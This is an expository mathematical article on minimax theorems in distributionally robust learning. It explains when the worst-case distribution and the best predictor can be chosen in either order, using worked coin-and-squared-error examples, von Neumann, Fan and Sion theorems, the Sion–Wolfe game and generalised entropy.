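# Minimax theorems for robust learning: when the worst distribution and the best predictor can be chosen in either order

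## What is the learner playing against, and what does changing the order of moves mean?

In statistics and machine learning, robust learning means choosing the predictor whose worst-case loss over a set of probability distributions is smallest. An ordinary learning method instead fits its predictor to one distribution, usually one estimated from the training data. Operations researchers have studied the robust problem since the 1950s and call it distributionally robust optimisation.

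In problems like this, one party minimises a quantity that another maximises. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is the same whichever party chooses first. John von Neumann proved the earliest one in 1928, for two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses. For a robust learner, such a theorem would mean that guarding against every distribution in the set leads to no greater loss than facing the single hardest one, knowing in advance which it is.

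### Risk, and why one distribution is not enough

Z is an observation that the learner will meet after training, such as a patient's record and diagnosis. The learner chooses a predictor f, and a loss ℓ(f, Z) measures how badly f does on Z. If Z follows the distribution P, the expected loss is called the risk, R(P, f) = E_P[ℓ(f, Z)]. A learner who knew P would choose the Bayes predictor for P, which minimises R(P, f) over the available predictors.

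In practice the learner has only a sample, and the predictor that scores best on a sample does so partly by luck. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace this problem through several fields, where it has names such as the optimizer's curse and overfitting. Even a perfect estimate of the population can become outdated, because the population may change between training and use, as when a hospital trains a model on its own patients and another hospital adopts it. Sometimes a person changes the data on purpose, and Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, count malicious manipulation as a source of distribution shift. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that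 seemingly negligible noise in an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer.

The robust learner responds by choosing a set of distributions, the ambiguity set Γ, that should include the one the predictor will face. Herbert Scarf, whom Kuhn and colleagues credit with pioneering the approach in 1958, studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, so his Γ contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Later authors used all distributions within some distance of the observed data. Γ can also be a short list of distributions. Every predictor f has a worst-case risk, the supremum of R(P, f) over P in Γ, which is the largest value or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that all the values stay below. A robust predictor makes this worst-case risk as small as possible.

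The learner considers the worst case rather than an average over Γ because an average needs weights. A learner who could assign those weights with confidence would face no ambiguity, since the weighted mixture is itself a single distribution. Kuhn and colleagues also appeal to psychology. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn whose proportions they do not know. This is evidence of how people choose, but only weak evidence that they choose well. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, decline to defend the worst-case criterion and warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. The most obvious problem is pessimism, since the learner must prepare for absurd distributions if Γ contains them.

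### A game against nature

Grünwald and Dawid describe the problem as a zero-sum game between a Decision Maker, here the learner, and Nature. The learner picks f to minimize R(P, f), and nature picks P from Γ to maximize it. Nature is a fictional player that represents the supremum over P. The learner has a real opponent only in a deliberate attack, not when the uncertainty comes from sampling noise.

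Suppose the learner commits to a predictor and nature then picks the distribution that hurts it most. The best guarantee the learner can secure is the upper value:

upper value = inf over f of sup over P in Γ of R(P, f)

Now reverse the order. Nature fixes a distribution, the learner sees which one it is and responds with the best predictor for it. Nature's best choice leads to the lower value:

lower value = sup over P in Γ of inf over f of R(P, f)

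(The infimum, the counterpart of the supremum, is the smallest value or the lower bound that the values approach.) Seeing the distribution gives the learner much less information than seeing the outcome. A learner who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time still cannot be sure how the next toss will land.

A very small case shows the difference. Let Y be 0 or 1, let the prediction be a number a, and let the loss be the squared error (Y − a)². The learner knows that the probability of Y = 1 is either 0.2 or 0.9, so Γ has two members. If that probability is p, the risk is

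p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = (a − p)² + p(1 − p)

The right-hand form shows that the best prediction for a known p is a = p, which still leaves a risk of p(1 − p).

When the learner moves second, the remaining risk is 0.16 if nature chose 0.2 and 0.09 if nature chose 0.9. Nature prefers the first, so the lower value is 0.16. When the learner moves first, each prediction has to face both distributions:

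| Prediction a | Risk if P(Y=1) = 0.2 | Risk if P(Y=1) = 0.9 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

If a is below 0.5, nature chooses 0.9, and if a is above 0.5, it chooses 0.2. In both cases moving a towards 0.5 lowers the loss, so the upper value is 0.25, at a = 0.5. The duality gap, which is the upper value minus the lower, is 0.09. Knowing in advance which of the two distributions holds would lower the learner's worst-case loss by this amount.

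Blanchet and colleagues distinguish the two orders of moves by whether the distribution changes before or after the learner chooses a predictor. If it changes after the predictor is deployed, the learner has in effect moved first, and the upper value is the relevant guarantee. If someone corrupts the data before the learner sees them, the adversary has moved first, and the learner can hope to undo the damage. They argue that this is why classical robust statistics produces more optimistic estimators. This second case corresponds only loosely to the lower value, which assumes that the learner sees P itself rather than a corrupted sample. Hardly any learner does, but the lower value is still useful as a benchmark and, when it equals the upper value, as another way to reach the same answer.

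### Why the second mover never does worse

In the example the learner did better by moving second. This holds in every such game, and the proof takes two lines. Fix any distribution P₀ in Γ. For every predictor f, R(P₀, f) ≤ sup over P of R(P, f), so taking the infimum over f on both sides gives

inf over f of R(P₀, f) ≤ upper value

The right-hand side does not depend on P₀, so the inequality still holds when we take the supremum over P₀ on the left, which makes the left-hand side the lower value.

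Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, gives essentially this argument. It requires no assumptions about the loss, the predictors or Γ, so the duality gap can never be negative. The hard part is showing that it is zero. Calder gives a smaller example of a positive gap than the one above. One player picks x from {−1, 1} to maximise the product xy, and the other picks y from the interval [−1, 1] to minimise it. If the minimiser moves second, the result is −1. If the minimiser moves first, the best choice is y = 0 and the result is 0. Calder attributes the gap to the hole in the middle of {−1, 1}. The set {0.2, 0.9} also has a hole in the middle.

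### What happens when nature may mix

To fill the hole, let Γ also contain every mixture of the two distributions. In a mixture with weight λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second, a biased coin picks one of the two distributions, and Y is then drawn from it. Here the mixtures give every p between 0.2 and 0.9.

The upper value stays at 0.25. At a = 0.5 the risk is 0.25 for every p, so the new distributions don't raise the worst-case risk, and the learner could not get below 0.25 even before they were added. The lower value rises to 0.25, which closes the gap. Nature can now choose p = 0.5 by putting weight 4/7 on the first distribution and 3/7 on the second, and the learner's best response then has a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

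The upper value stayed put because the risk of a fixed predictor is linear in the distribution:

R(λP₀ + (1 − λ)P₁, f) = λR(P₀, f) + (1 − λ)R(P₁, f)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, which never exceeds the larger of them, so no mixture is worse for f than its worst component. This holds for every predictor, so adding mixtures leaves every worst-case risk unchanged, and therefore also the upper value and the set of robust predictors. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) gives the general result that replacing an ambiguity set by its convex hull, the set of all its mixtures, does not change the upper value. Under that paper's continuity conditions, adding the limits of mixtures does not change it either.

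Training methods use the same fact in the other direction. When Γ is a list of groups, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) replaces the search for the worst group with a search over weights on the groups. This search is a linear programme, so it has an optimum at a corner, where all the weight is on one group.

The lower value behaves differently because the learner responds to the mixture. Nature's pay-off is then the smallest risk achievable under P, which statisticians call the generalised entropy of P. This is a minimum over many linear functions, so it is concave, which means its value at a mixture is at least the average of its values at the distributions being mixed, and often more. In the example it is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 and 0.09 at the ends and 0.25 in the middle. The risk is higher under the mixture because the learner knows the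 weights of the coin but not how it fell, and so can't fit its prediction to the distribution that was drawn.

One can therefore assume that Γ is convex without changing the robust predictor. This adds the distribution with p = 0.5, which was not among the learner's original candidates, and someone who is sure that the truth is 0.2 or 0.9 may reasonably object to calling it a possibility. The learner can still use it in the calculation as a strategy for nature without believing that it could be the true distribution.

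The argument needs the criterion to be an expected loss, or at least a quantity that is never larger for a mixture than for every distribution in it. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) considers losses that are a ratio of two expectations and concludes that the usual guarantee over mixtures no longer holds for them. These losses are not linear in the distribution, but the conclusion looks too strong for a plain ratio with a positive denominator. A mixture's ratio always lies between the smallest and largest of its components' ratios, so the worst case is still at one of the original distributions. Variance is a clearer failure, since the variance of Y is 0.16 and 0.09 under the two original distributions but 0.25 under their even mixture.

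A convex Γ does not close every gap either. The 2020 paper on Markov decision processes also has a counterexample in which p may be anything from 0 to 1 and the loss is −(Y − a)², so the learner is rewarded for being far from the outcome. If the learner commits first, its best choice is a = 0.5, for a worst-case loss of −0.25. If it moves second, it gets −0.5 even against nature's best choice of p. The gap arises here because the loss is not convex in the learner's action a. Tossing a fair coin between a = 0 and a = 1 gives an expected loss of −0.5 under every p, but this helps only if nature has to choose before the coin lands. In that paper's version of the game, nature reacts to the action the controller actually takes, so randomising gains nothing. A description of who moves first must therefore also specify what the second mover sees.

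### Equal values, attained optima and saddle points

People often run together three statements about such a game. One is that the upper and lower values are equal. Another is that the optima exist, meaning that some robust predictor attains the upper value and some least favourable distribution attains the lower. The strongest is that the game has a saddle point, a pair (P*, f*) in which f* is best against P* and P* is worst for f*:

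R(P, f*) ≤ R(P*, f*) ≤ R(P*, f) for every P in Γ and every f

Game theorists call the same pair a Nash equilibrium, since neither side gains by changing its move alone.

Suppose first that f* is a robust predictor and P* a least favourable distribution. Then

lower value = inf over f of R(P*, f) ≤ R(P*, f*) ≤ sup over P of R(P, f*) = upper value

If the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too. Equality in the first inequality means that f* is best against P*, and equality in the second means that P* is worst for f*. So if the values are equal and both optima exist, f* and P* form a saddle point. Conversely, a saddle point makes the values equal and provides both optima. Calder proves this equivalence, and Grünwald and Dawid give it for their game. The University of Michigan's 2025 lecture notes *Minimax theorems* describe saddle points and equal values as "(almost) equivalent",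 with "almost" covering the cases where an optimum doesn't exist.

Small changes to the example produce those cases. Suppose the learner knows that p is at least 0.2 and strictly less than 0.5. Nature can push p towards 0.5 and the remaining risk towards 0.25 without reaching either. Both values are 0.25 and a = 0.5 is a robust predictor, but no distribution is least favourable. If instead p ranges over all the mixtures again but the prediction a = 0.5 is forbidden, the learner can bring the worst-case risk as close to 0.25 as desired, but no permitted prediction attains it.

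| Game | Values equal? | Robust predictor | Least favourable distribution | Saddle point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.2 or 0.9 | No: 0.16 and 0.25 | a = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | No |
| p from 0.2 to 0.9 | Yes: 0.25 | a = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | Yes |
| p from 0.2 up to but excluding 0.5 | Yes: 0.25 | a = 0.5 | None | No |
| p from 0.2 to 0.9, with a = 0.5 forbidden | Yes: 0.25 | None | p = 0.5 | No |

In the top row, both optima exist but the game has no saddle point, because against p = 0.2 the learner does better with a = 0.2 than with a = 0.5.

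Theorems in this area tend to treat the three statements separately, so a reader has to check which one a given result proves. Sion's theorem, the usual tool for proving that the values are equal, does not by itself guarantee that both optima exist. Shafiee and colleagues, who take Γ to be a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, prove equal values and the existence of a robust predictor under one set of conditions, and equal values and the existence of a least favourable distribution under another. Their theorem gives the equilibrium only when both sets of conditions hold.

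At a saddle point, P* is the worst distribution for f*, but it may not be the worst for other predictors. For example, a = 0.4 has a risk of 0.26 under the least favourable p = 0.5, but 0.34 under p = 0.9. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers a similar case, repeated decisions under uncertain transition probabilities. If the adversary can choose those probabilities separately for each state and action from a compact set, the value is the same whoever plays first, even if the set is not convex. The paper cautions that this equality does not imply that any one choice of transition probabilities is worst for all policies at once.

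## Which theorems make the order irrelevant, and what does each condition do?

Von Neumann's 1928 theorem covers games in which both players choose from finite lists and may choose at random. Suppose the learner has m predictors f₁, …, f_m and nature has n distributions P₁, …, P_n. The learner draws a predictor with probabilities x₁, …, x_m, and nature draws a distribution with probabilities y₁, …, y_n. If A is the table of risks, with R(P_j, f_i) in row i and column j, the expected loss is the sum of x_i R(P_j, f_i) y_j over all i and j, or xᵀAy for short. Von Neumann proved that

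min over x of max over y of xᵀAy = max over y of min over x of xᵀAy

The theorem puts no condition on the numbers in the table. Both players have an optimal choice of probabilities, so every such game has a saddle point. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the equation through the order of moves. The player who moves second knows the opponent's probabilities but not the result of the draw, and this knowledge gives no advantage against an opponent who chose the probabilities optimally.

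Guessing a coin shows why it matters whether the learner can randomize. The learner guesses whether Y will be 0 or 1 under the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Nature chooses p, the probability that Y = 1, anywhere from 0 to 1. If the learner must first commit to a definite guess, nature makes the other outcome certain, so the upper value is 1. If nature commits first, the learner guesses the likelier outcome, and the expected loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is largest at p = 1/2, so the lower value is 1/2.

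Now let the learner guess 1 with probability q. The risk becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals 1/2 for every p when q = 1/2. The upper value drops to 1/2. The lower value doesn't change, because for a known p the risk of a random guess is an average of the risks of the two definite guesses, and so can't be lower than the smaller one. In the example with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, mixing helped nature instead, by raising the lower value. In general, randomising helps the player who moves first.

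### A proof with a hyperplane

Simons (1995), in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, recounts that von Neumann's own argument was topological and that Jean Ville gave the first elementary proof in 1938. The proof below uses only the geometry of convex sets. (Another proof lets the players meet repeatedly and adjust their probabilities as they go.)

Each randomised predictor corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are its risks under P₁, …, P_n. If the coin game has one distribution that always gives 0 and another that always gives 1, guessing 0 is the point (0, 1), guessing 1 is the point (1, 0), and the random guesses fill the line segment between them. A predictor's worst-case risk is the largest coordinate of its point.

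Let V be the upper value and λ any number below V. We want a mixture of nature's distributions under which every predictor has risk above λ.

1. Let K be the set of all points whose coordinates are each at least as large as those of some randomised predictor. K is closed and convex. It does not contain the point L = (λ, …, λ), because then some predictor would have a worst-case risk of at most λ, which is less than V.
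2. Let k be the point of K nearest to L, and let z = k − L. For any other point w in K, the segment from k to w lies in K, so moving along it cannot reduce the distance to L. It follows that z · (w − k) ≥ 0, and therefore z · (w − L) ≥ z · (k − L) = |z|² > 0. The hyperplane through L perpendicular to z thus has all of K on one side.
3. No coordinate of z is negative. K contains points with that coordinate arbitrarily large, and for those points z · (w − L) would be negative.
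4. Divide z by the sum of its coordinates to get probabilities y. Then y · w > λ for every w in K. If w represents a predictor, y · w is its risk under the mixture with weights y.

So the lower value is at least λ. Since λ could be any number below V, the lower value is at least V, and it can never exceed V, so the two are equal. Nature's optimal mixture is given by the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. In the coin game, the nearest point k is (1/2, 1/2), so z points equally along both axes and y is the fair coin.

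The proof requires K to be convex. Randomising guarantees this but is not always necessary. With squared error, the risk of the average of two predictions is at most the average of their risks under any distribution, so the midpoint between two deterministic predictions already belongs to K without randomising.

### Fan's theorem and the compact side

A learner rarely chooses from a finite list, and nature's distributions usually form a continuum. Ky Fan's 1952 report *Minimax Theorems* extends the result to infinite sets, using the notion of convexity that the hyperplane proof needs. For the learner, this means that for any two predictors and any weights, some permitted predictor has a risk no greater than the weighted average of theirs under every distribution in Γ. Concavity for nature means that for any two distributions in Γ and any weights, some distribution in Γ gives every permitted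 predictor a risk no smaller than the weighted average of its risks under those two. Neither set needs to be part of a vector space.

Fan's theorem concerns a function f(x, y) that one player minimises over x in a set X and the other maximises over y in a set Y. It assumes that

- X is compact, while Y may be any set;
- f is convex on X and concave on Y in Fan's sense;
- f is lower semicontinuous in x for every y.

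Then min over x of sup over y of f(x, y) = sup over y of min over x of f(x, y).

A set is compact if, whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. In finite dimensions, this means the set is closed and bounded. Lower semicontinuity means that as points x₁, x₂, … approach x, the value at x is no larger than the limit of the values at those points, so the function can jump down at x but not up. Upper semicontinuity allows only upward jumps.

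The theorem imposes topological conditions only on the player choosing x, and it guarantees that the minimum over x exists but not that the supremum over y is attained. Robust learning mostly uses the version with the players exchanged. In that version, if Γ is compact and the risk is upper semicontinuous in P, the values are equal and a least favourable distribution exists, though a robust predictor may not.

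The same hyperplane idea proves this second version, and *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) uses a similar argument. Let λ be any number above the lower value. For each predictor f, the set of distributions P in Γ with R(P, f) < λ is open, by upper semicontinuity. These sets cover Γ, because for every P in Γ some predictor has a risk below λ. Since Γ is compact, finitely many of these sets cover it, so there are predictors f₁, …, f_m such that every P in Γ gives at least one of them a risk below λ.

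Each P in Γ gives a point (R(P, f₁), …, R(P, f_m)). These points form a convex set, because Γ is convex and risk is linear in P. None of them has every coordinate at least λ, so a hyperplane separates the set from the points that do have every coordinate at least λ. As before, the hyperplane's direction gives probabilities x₁, …, x_m, and the average of R(P, f₁), …, R(P, f_m) under these weights is at most λ for every P in Γ. By convexity on the learner's side, a single permitted predictor has risk no greater than this average for every P in Γ. Its worst-case risk is therefore at most λ, so the upper value cannot exceed the lower value.

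The argument uses no topology on the set of predictors. This is convenient because the class of all functions from inputs to predictions is not compact in most natural topologies.

The usual way to ensure that both players have an optimal choice is to require that both sets be compact and that R(P, f) be lower semicontinuous in f and upper semicontinuous in P. These choices form a saddle point if the two values are equal. Fan shows that, under these conditions, the values are equal if and only if, for any finite lists of predictors f_i and distributions P_k, there are a predictor f₀ and a distribution P₀ such that R(P_k, f₀) ≤ R(P₀, f_i) for every i and k.

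Calder instead uses calculus to prove that a saddle point exists for continuous payoffs on compact convex sets in finite dimensions. A pair (P, f) is a saddle point exactly when R(P′, f) ≤ R(P, f′) for every distribution P′ that nature could switch to and every predictor f′ that the learner could switch to. Calder squares the violations of this inequality and integrates them over all P′ and f′. The total is continuous in (P, f), so it has a minimum on the compact set. A small step from the minimiser towards any other pair cannot reduce the total. Together with convexity, this implies that the minimum is zero, so the minimiser is a saddle point.

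### Sion's theorem and quasi-convexity

Before Maurice Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958), some proofs separated convex sets and others used fixed points, and the two kinds gave different results. Sion unified them with a weaker condition on the shape of the payoff. A function is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set, and quasi-concave if the points where it is at least c form one. Every convex function is quasi-convex, and so are some non-convex functions, such as a curve that rises steeply from its minimum and then flattens out.

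*Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) has a clean modern statement. Let X and Y be non-empty convex subsets of topological vector spaces, with X compact. Suppose f(x, y) is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in x for every y, and upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in y for every x. Then

min over x of sup over y of f(x, y) = sup over y of min over x of f(x, y)

Sion's theorem has a weaker shape condition than Fan's, but it requires semicontinuity in both variables. Fan's requires it only in the variable that ranges over the compact set, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

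Sion's theorem requires the risk to be quasi-convex in the prediction under every P in Γ. A loss that is quasi-convex for each outcome doesn't guarantee this, because a sum of quasi-convex functions is often not quasi-convex. Suppose Y is 0 or 1, the prediction a lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is the square root of |Y − a|. This loss is quasi-convex in a for each outcome. But if both outcomes are equally likely, the risk is 0.5 at a = 0 and at a = 1 and about 0.71 at a = 0.5, so the predictions with a risk of at most 0.6 don't form a convex set. If nature may choose any probability for Y = 1, a learner who must predict first does best with a = 0.5, which has a worst-case risk of about 0.71, while the lower value is 0.5. The two values differ even though the loss is continuous and the sets of predictions and distributions are compact.

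Quasi-concavity is more useful on nature's side. A ratio of two expectations with a positive denominator is quasi-concave in P, because the condition "ratio at least c" becomes a linear inequality in P after multiplying by the denominator. Sion's theorem can therefore apply to such criteria, as long as they are also quasi-convex in the predictor.

### The conditions in a learner's terms

For ordinary expected loss the conditions translate as follows.

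| Condition in the theorem | Meaning for the learner | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nature's set is convex | Γ contains every mixture of its members | After adding the mixtures, which never changes the upper value |
| Payoff concave in P | A mixture is at least as bad as the average of its parts | Always, since risk is linear in P |
| Payoff convex in f | Some permitted predictor does at least as well as the average of two others under every P | Convex class and convex loss, or randomised predictors |
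| Payoff upper semicontinuous in P | Risk never drops suddenly in the limit | Loss continuous in the data and bounded |
| One set is compact | Γ or the predictor class has no missing limits | Often Γ, if the data are bounded |

The class of predictors is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The class of all functions and the class of linear functions are both convex. The loss must also be convex in the prediction, which is true of squared error and logarithmic loss but not of 0–1 loss. When both properties hold, the risk of an averaged predictor is at most the average of the original predictors' risks under each distribution, which is Fan's condition. If either property fails, the learner can still satisfy the condition by randomising over predictors, because a randomised predictor's risk is linear in its probabilities.

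Whether Γ is compact and the expected loss is continuous in P depends on how convergence of distributions is defined. The usual choice is weak convergence, under which P₁, P₂, … converge to P if the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges to its expectation under P. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) uses the standard fact that, when the data lie in a compact space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the set of all distributions on that space is compact and the expectation of a continuous function is continuous in P. If the loss is continuous in the data, any closed convex subset of these distributions therefore meets the conditions on nature's side.

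When the data are unbounded, the risk can fail to be continuous in the distribution. Let P_n put probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 0. As n grows, P_n converges weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on 0. If the loss equals the value, the risk is 1 under every P_n but 0 under the limit distribution. Upper semicontinuity rules out this kind of drop.

Authors in robust optimisation therefore check the properties of Γ separately. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define ambiguity sets as all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution. They require the distance measure to be quasi-convex and weakly lower semicontinuous, which makes these sets convex and weakly closed. A closed set is not always compact, so a minimax theorem needs a further condition. They also let the learner choose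 from any non-empty closed set of parameters, convex or not. Under assumptions this general, none of the theorems above guarantees that the two values are equal.

### Losses that can be infinite

Logarithmic loss is −log q(Y), where q(Y) is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is infinite if that probability is zero. The risk of a q that gives some outcome probability zero is also not upper semicontinuous in P, because it may be finite under a distribution that never produces that outcome, yet infinite under others arbitrarily close to that distribution.

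If Y has finitely many possible values, the learner can avoid the problem by excluding every predictor that gives some outcome probability zero. The remaining predictors form a convex set, and their risks are finite and continuous in P. If Γ is convex and closed, the version of Fan's theorem with compact Γ applies to them, so the two values are equal for this smaller class.

Leaving these predictors out changes neither value. Replacing any q with (1 − ε)q plus ε times the uniform distribution gives every outcome at least 1 − ε times its old probability, so the loss rises by at most log(1/(1 − ε)), whatever the outcome. This bound goes to zero with ε.

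Some theorems allow infinite payoffs. *A non-convex relaxed version of minimax theorems* (2023) has a result for functions that may take the values +∞ and −∞, and its conditions include a compact convex set for the maximiser and a payoff that is concave and upper semicontinuous on that set. When payoffs are unbounded in both directions, the expected payoff may be undefined for some pairs of random strategies, because its positive and negative parts are both infinite (*Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets*, 2016). This cannot happen with losses that are never negative.

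### Without compactness

Suppose the learner chooses any real number a, nature chooses any p greater than 0, and the loss is aZ, where Z is a positive quantity with mean p. The risk is then a·p, which is continuous and linear in each variable.

If the learner commits to a positive a, nature can make the loss arbitrarily large. If a is negative, nature lets p approach 0, and the loss approaches 0 from below. The upper value is therefore 0. If nature commits first, the learner can answer any positive p with an arbitrarily large negative a, so the lower value is −∞. Both sets are convex, and compactness is the only condition that fails.

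Making either set compact closes the gap. If a has to lie between −1 and 1, the lower value rises to 0, because nature can make the learner's gain arbitrarily small by choosing a small p. The choice a = 0 is then a robust predictor, but no distribution is least favourable, as Fan's theorem leads one to expect when only the learner's set is compact. If instead p has to lie between 1 and 2, both values are −∞, which the theorem allows because it guarantees equal values but not finite ones.

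Randomising doesn't make up for missing compactness. If two players each name a positive integer and the larger one wins, then even when both may randomise, whoever moves second, knowing the other's distribution, can win with probability as close to 1 as they like.

Compactness is still more than the theorems strictly need. Predictions and regression weights are often unbounded in practice, and a loss that grows quickly enough can replace compactness. *Square functions and the Hamming cube* (2017) quotes a theorem for players who each choose a number from a closed convex set, which may be unbounded. The payoff must be continuous, concave for the maximiser and convex for the minimiser. The maximiser must have at least one choice against which the payoff tends to +∞ as the minimiser's number grows in absolute value, and the minimiser must have one against which it tends to −∞ as the maximiser's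 number does. A saddle point then exists. Squared error with an unrestricted prediction satisfies the condition on the minimiser's number, since a huge prediction has a huge risk under any one distribution. The game a·p fails it, because for every positive p the payoff goes to −∞ as a does.

Calder proves a version of the minimax theorem for payoffs of the form ½wᵀSw − wᵀAx − g(x), where the minimiser chooses any vector w, the maximiser chooses x from a compact convex set, S is a fixed positive semidefinite matrix and g is convex. Robust linear regression with squared error has this form if the distribution of the inputs is known and only their relation to the labels is uncertain. For each x that the maximiser would consider, the best w lies in a ball whose radius doesn't depend on x, so w can be restricted to that ball, which makes both players' choice sets compact.

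### Without continuity

A small change to the coin game shows the role of semicontinuity. The learner now reports a score a between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule turns the score into the guess 1 if a ≥ 1/2 and the guess 0 otherwise. The risk is p for scores below 1/2 and 1 − p for scores of 1/2 or more. This is a single step in a, so it is quasi-convex for every p, and both players choose from a compact interval. The values are still 1 and 1/2, as they were for definite guesses. The only condition of Sion's theorem that fails is lower semicontinuity in a, because when p is less than 1/2 the risk jumps up from p to 1 − p as a reaches 1/2. Sion's paper uses a similar example, with values of 0 and 1, to show that the condition can't be weakened appreciably even when both players choose from the interval [0, 1].

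In that game the learner can close the gap by randomising over scores. More generally, by Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem, the upper and lower values are equal if both players choose from compact sets, the payoff is upper or lower semicontinuous in the two choices jointly, and both players may use any probability distribution over their choices. The payoff need not be convex or concave. For bounded payoffs, the result follows from Fan's theorem, because the probability distributions on a compact set form a compact convex set and the expected payoff is linear in them.

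Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957 that randomising can fail without semicontinuity. In their game, nature picks x and the learner picks y, both between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2;
- 1 otherwise.

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates the result when both players may randomise freely. The lower value is 1/3, which nature guarantees by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The upper value is 3/7, which the learner achieves by choosing 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Each player has an optimal strategy, but the two do not form a saddle point.

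Aspect and Ewerhart trace the gap to a contest in which each player tries to choose the number closest to 1/2 while staying below it. Whatever probability distribution a player commits to, the probability it gives to the interval from 1/2 − ε up to but excluding 1/2 shrinks to zero as ε does. An opponent who has seen the distribution can therefore choose a number close enough to 1/2 to win with probability as close to 1 as they like.

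Small changes to the game can make the two values equal. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, change the payoff at the single point x = 1, y = 0 from 1 to 0. The game then has a saddle point, in which both players choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The altered payoff is still neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for equal values. Aspect and Ewerhart replace the 1/2 in the definition of the loss with another number α. If α is between 1/2 and 1, both values are 1/3, and if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, both are 1/2. The two values differ only at α = 1/2.

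Aspect and Ewerhart's main experiment shows that a numerical search for a duality gap on a finite grid can miss it. They restrict both players to n + 1 equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Von Neumann's theorem then applies, so the gap is zero on every grid, however fine. For every even n from 4 upwards the common value is 2/5, which lies between the true lower and upper values. For odd n from 5 upwards it is 3/7, the upper value of the original game. When n is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the grid misses the line y = x + 1/2. When Aspect and Ewerhart adjust the payoff to restore that line, the value becomes 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, depending on which player the adjustment favours. The value 1/2 is larger than the upper value of the original game.

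## What does the problem become when the distribution is chosen first?

If nature fixes the distribution first, the learner responds with the Bayes predictor for it. The loss that remains is the generalised entropy

H(P) = inf over f of R(P, f)

When the distribution P is chosen first, the learner can fit the predictor to it, and the lowest achievable expected loss is the entropy H(P). The lower value is therefore the supremum of H(P) over Γ. Finding it only requires a search for the distribution that is hardest to predict, whereas the learner's own problem has a maximisation over distributions inside a minimisation over predictors. When the lower and upper values are equal, the entropy of that distribution is also the best guarantee for a learner who moves first.

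As in the coin game, letting the learner randomise doesn't change H.

### Why the entropy is concave

Take two distributions P₀ and P₁ and mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ to get P_λ. For every predictor f, linearity of the risk gives

R(P_λ, f) = λR(P₀, f) + (1 − λ)R(P₁, f) ≥ λH(P₀) + (1 − λ)H(P₁)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on f, so taking the infimum over f on the left gives H(P_λ) ≥ λH(P₀) + (1 − λ)H(P₁), which means H is concave. If Γ is convex, every local maximum of H over Γ is therefore a global maximum.

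With two outcomes, this can be drawn as a graph with the probability of the second outcome on the horizontal axis and the risk on the vertical axis. Each predictor's risk is a straight line, H is the lower edge of all the lines together, and the Bayes predictor for P gives a line that touches H at P. Grünwald and Dawid also work in reverse, starting from any finite concave function of the probabilities of finitely many outcomes and building a loss from its tangents. The generalised entropy of that loss is the original function.

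### The entropies of four losses

For logarithmic loss the learner announces a forecast q, and the risk splits into two sums:

E_P[−log q(X)] = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to q, written KL(P, q). It is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Setting q = p therefore leaves only the first sum, the Shannon entropy.

The Brier loss of a forecast q is the squared distance between q and the vector with 1 at the observed outcome and 0 elsewhere. The risk of q is Σ(q(x) − p(x))² + 1 − Σp(x)², so the best forecast is again p. Under squared error, the risk of predicting a number a is (a − mean)² plus the variance. Under 0–1 loss, the learner names one outcome and errs whenever another occurs.

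| Loss | Bayes predictor | H(P) | H for a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | The forecast p | −Σ p(x) log p(x) | 1.79 nats |
| Brier | The forecast p | 1 − Σ p(x)² | 0.83 |
| Squared error | The mean | Variance | 2.92 |
| 0–1 | A most probable outcome | 1 − largest p(x) | 0.83 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

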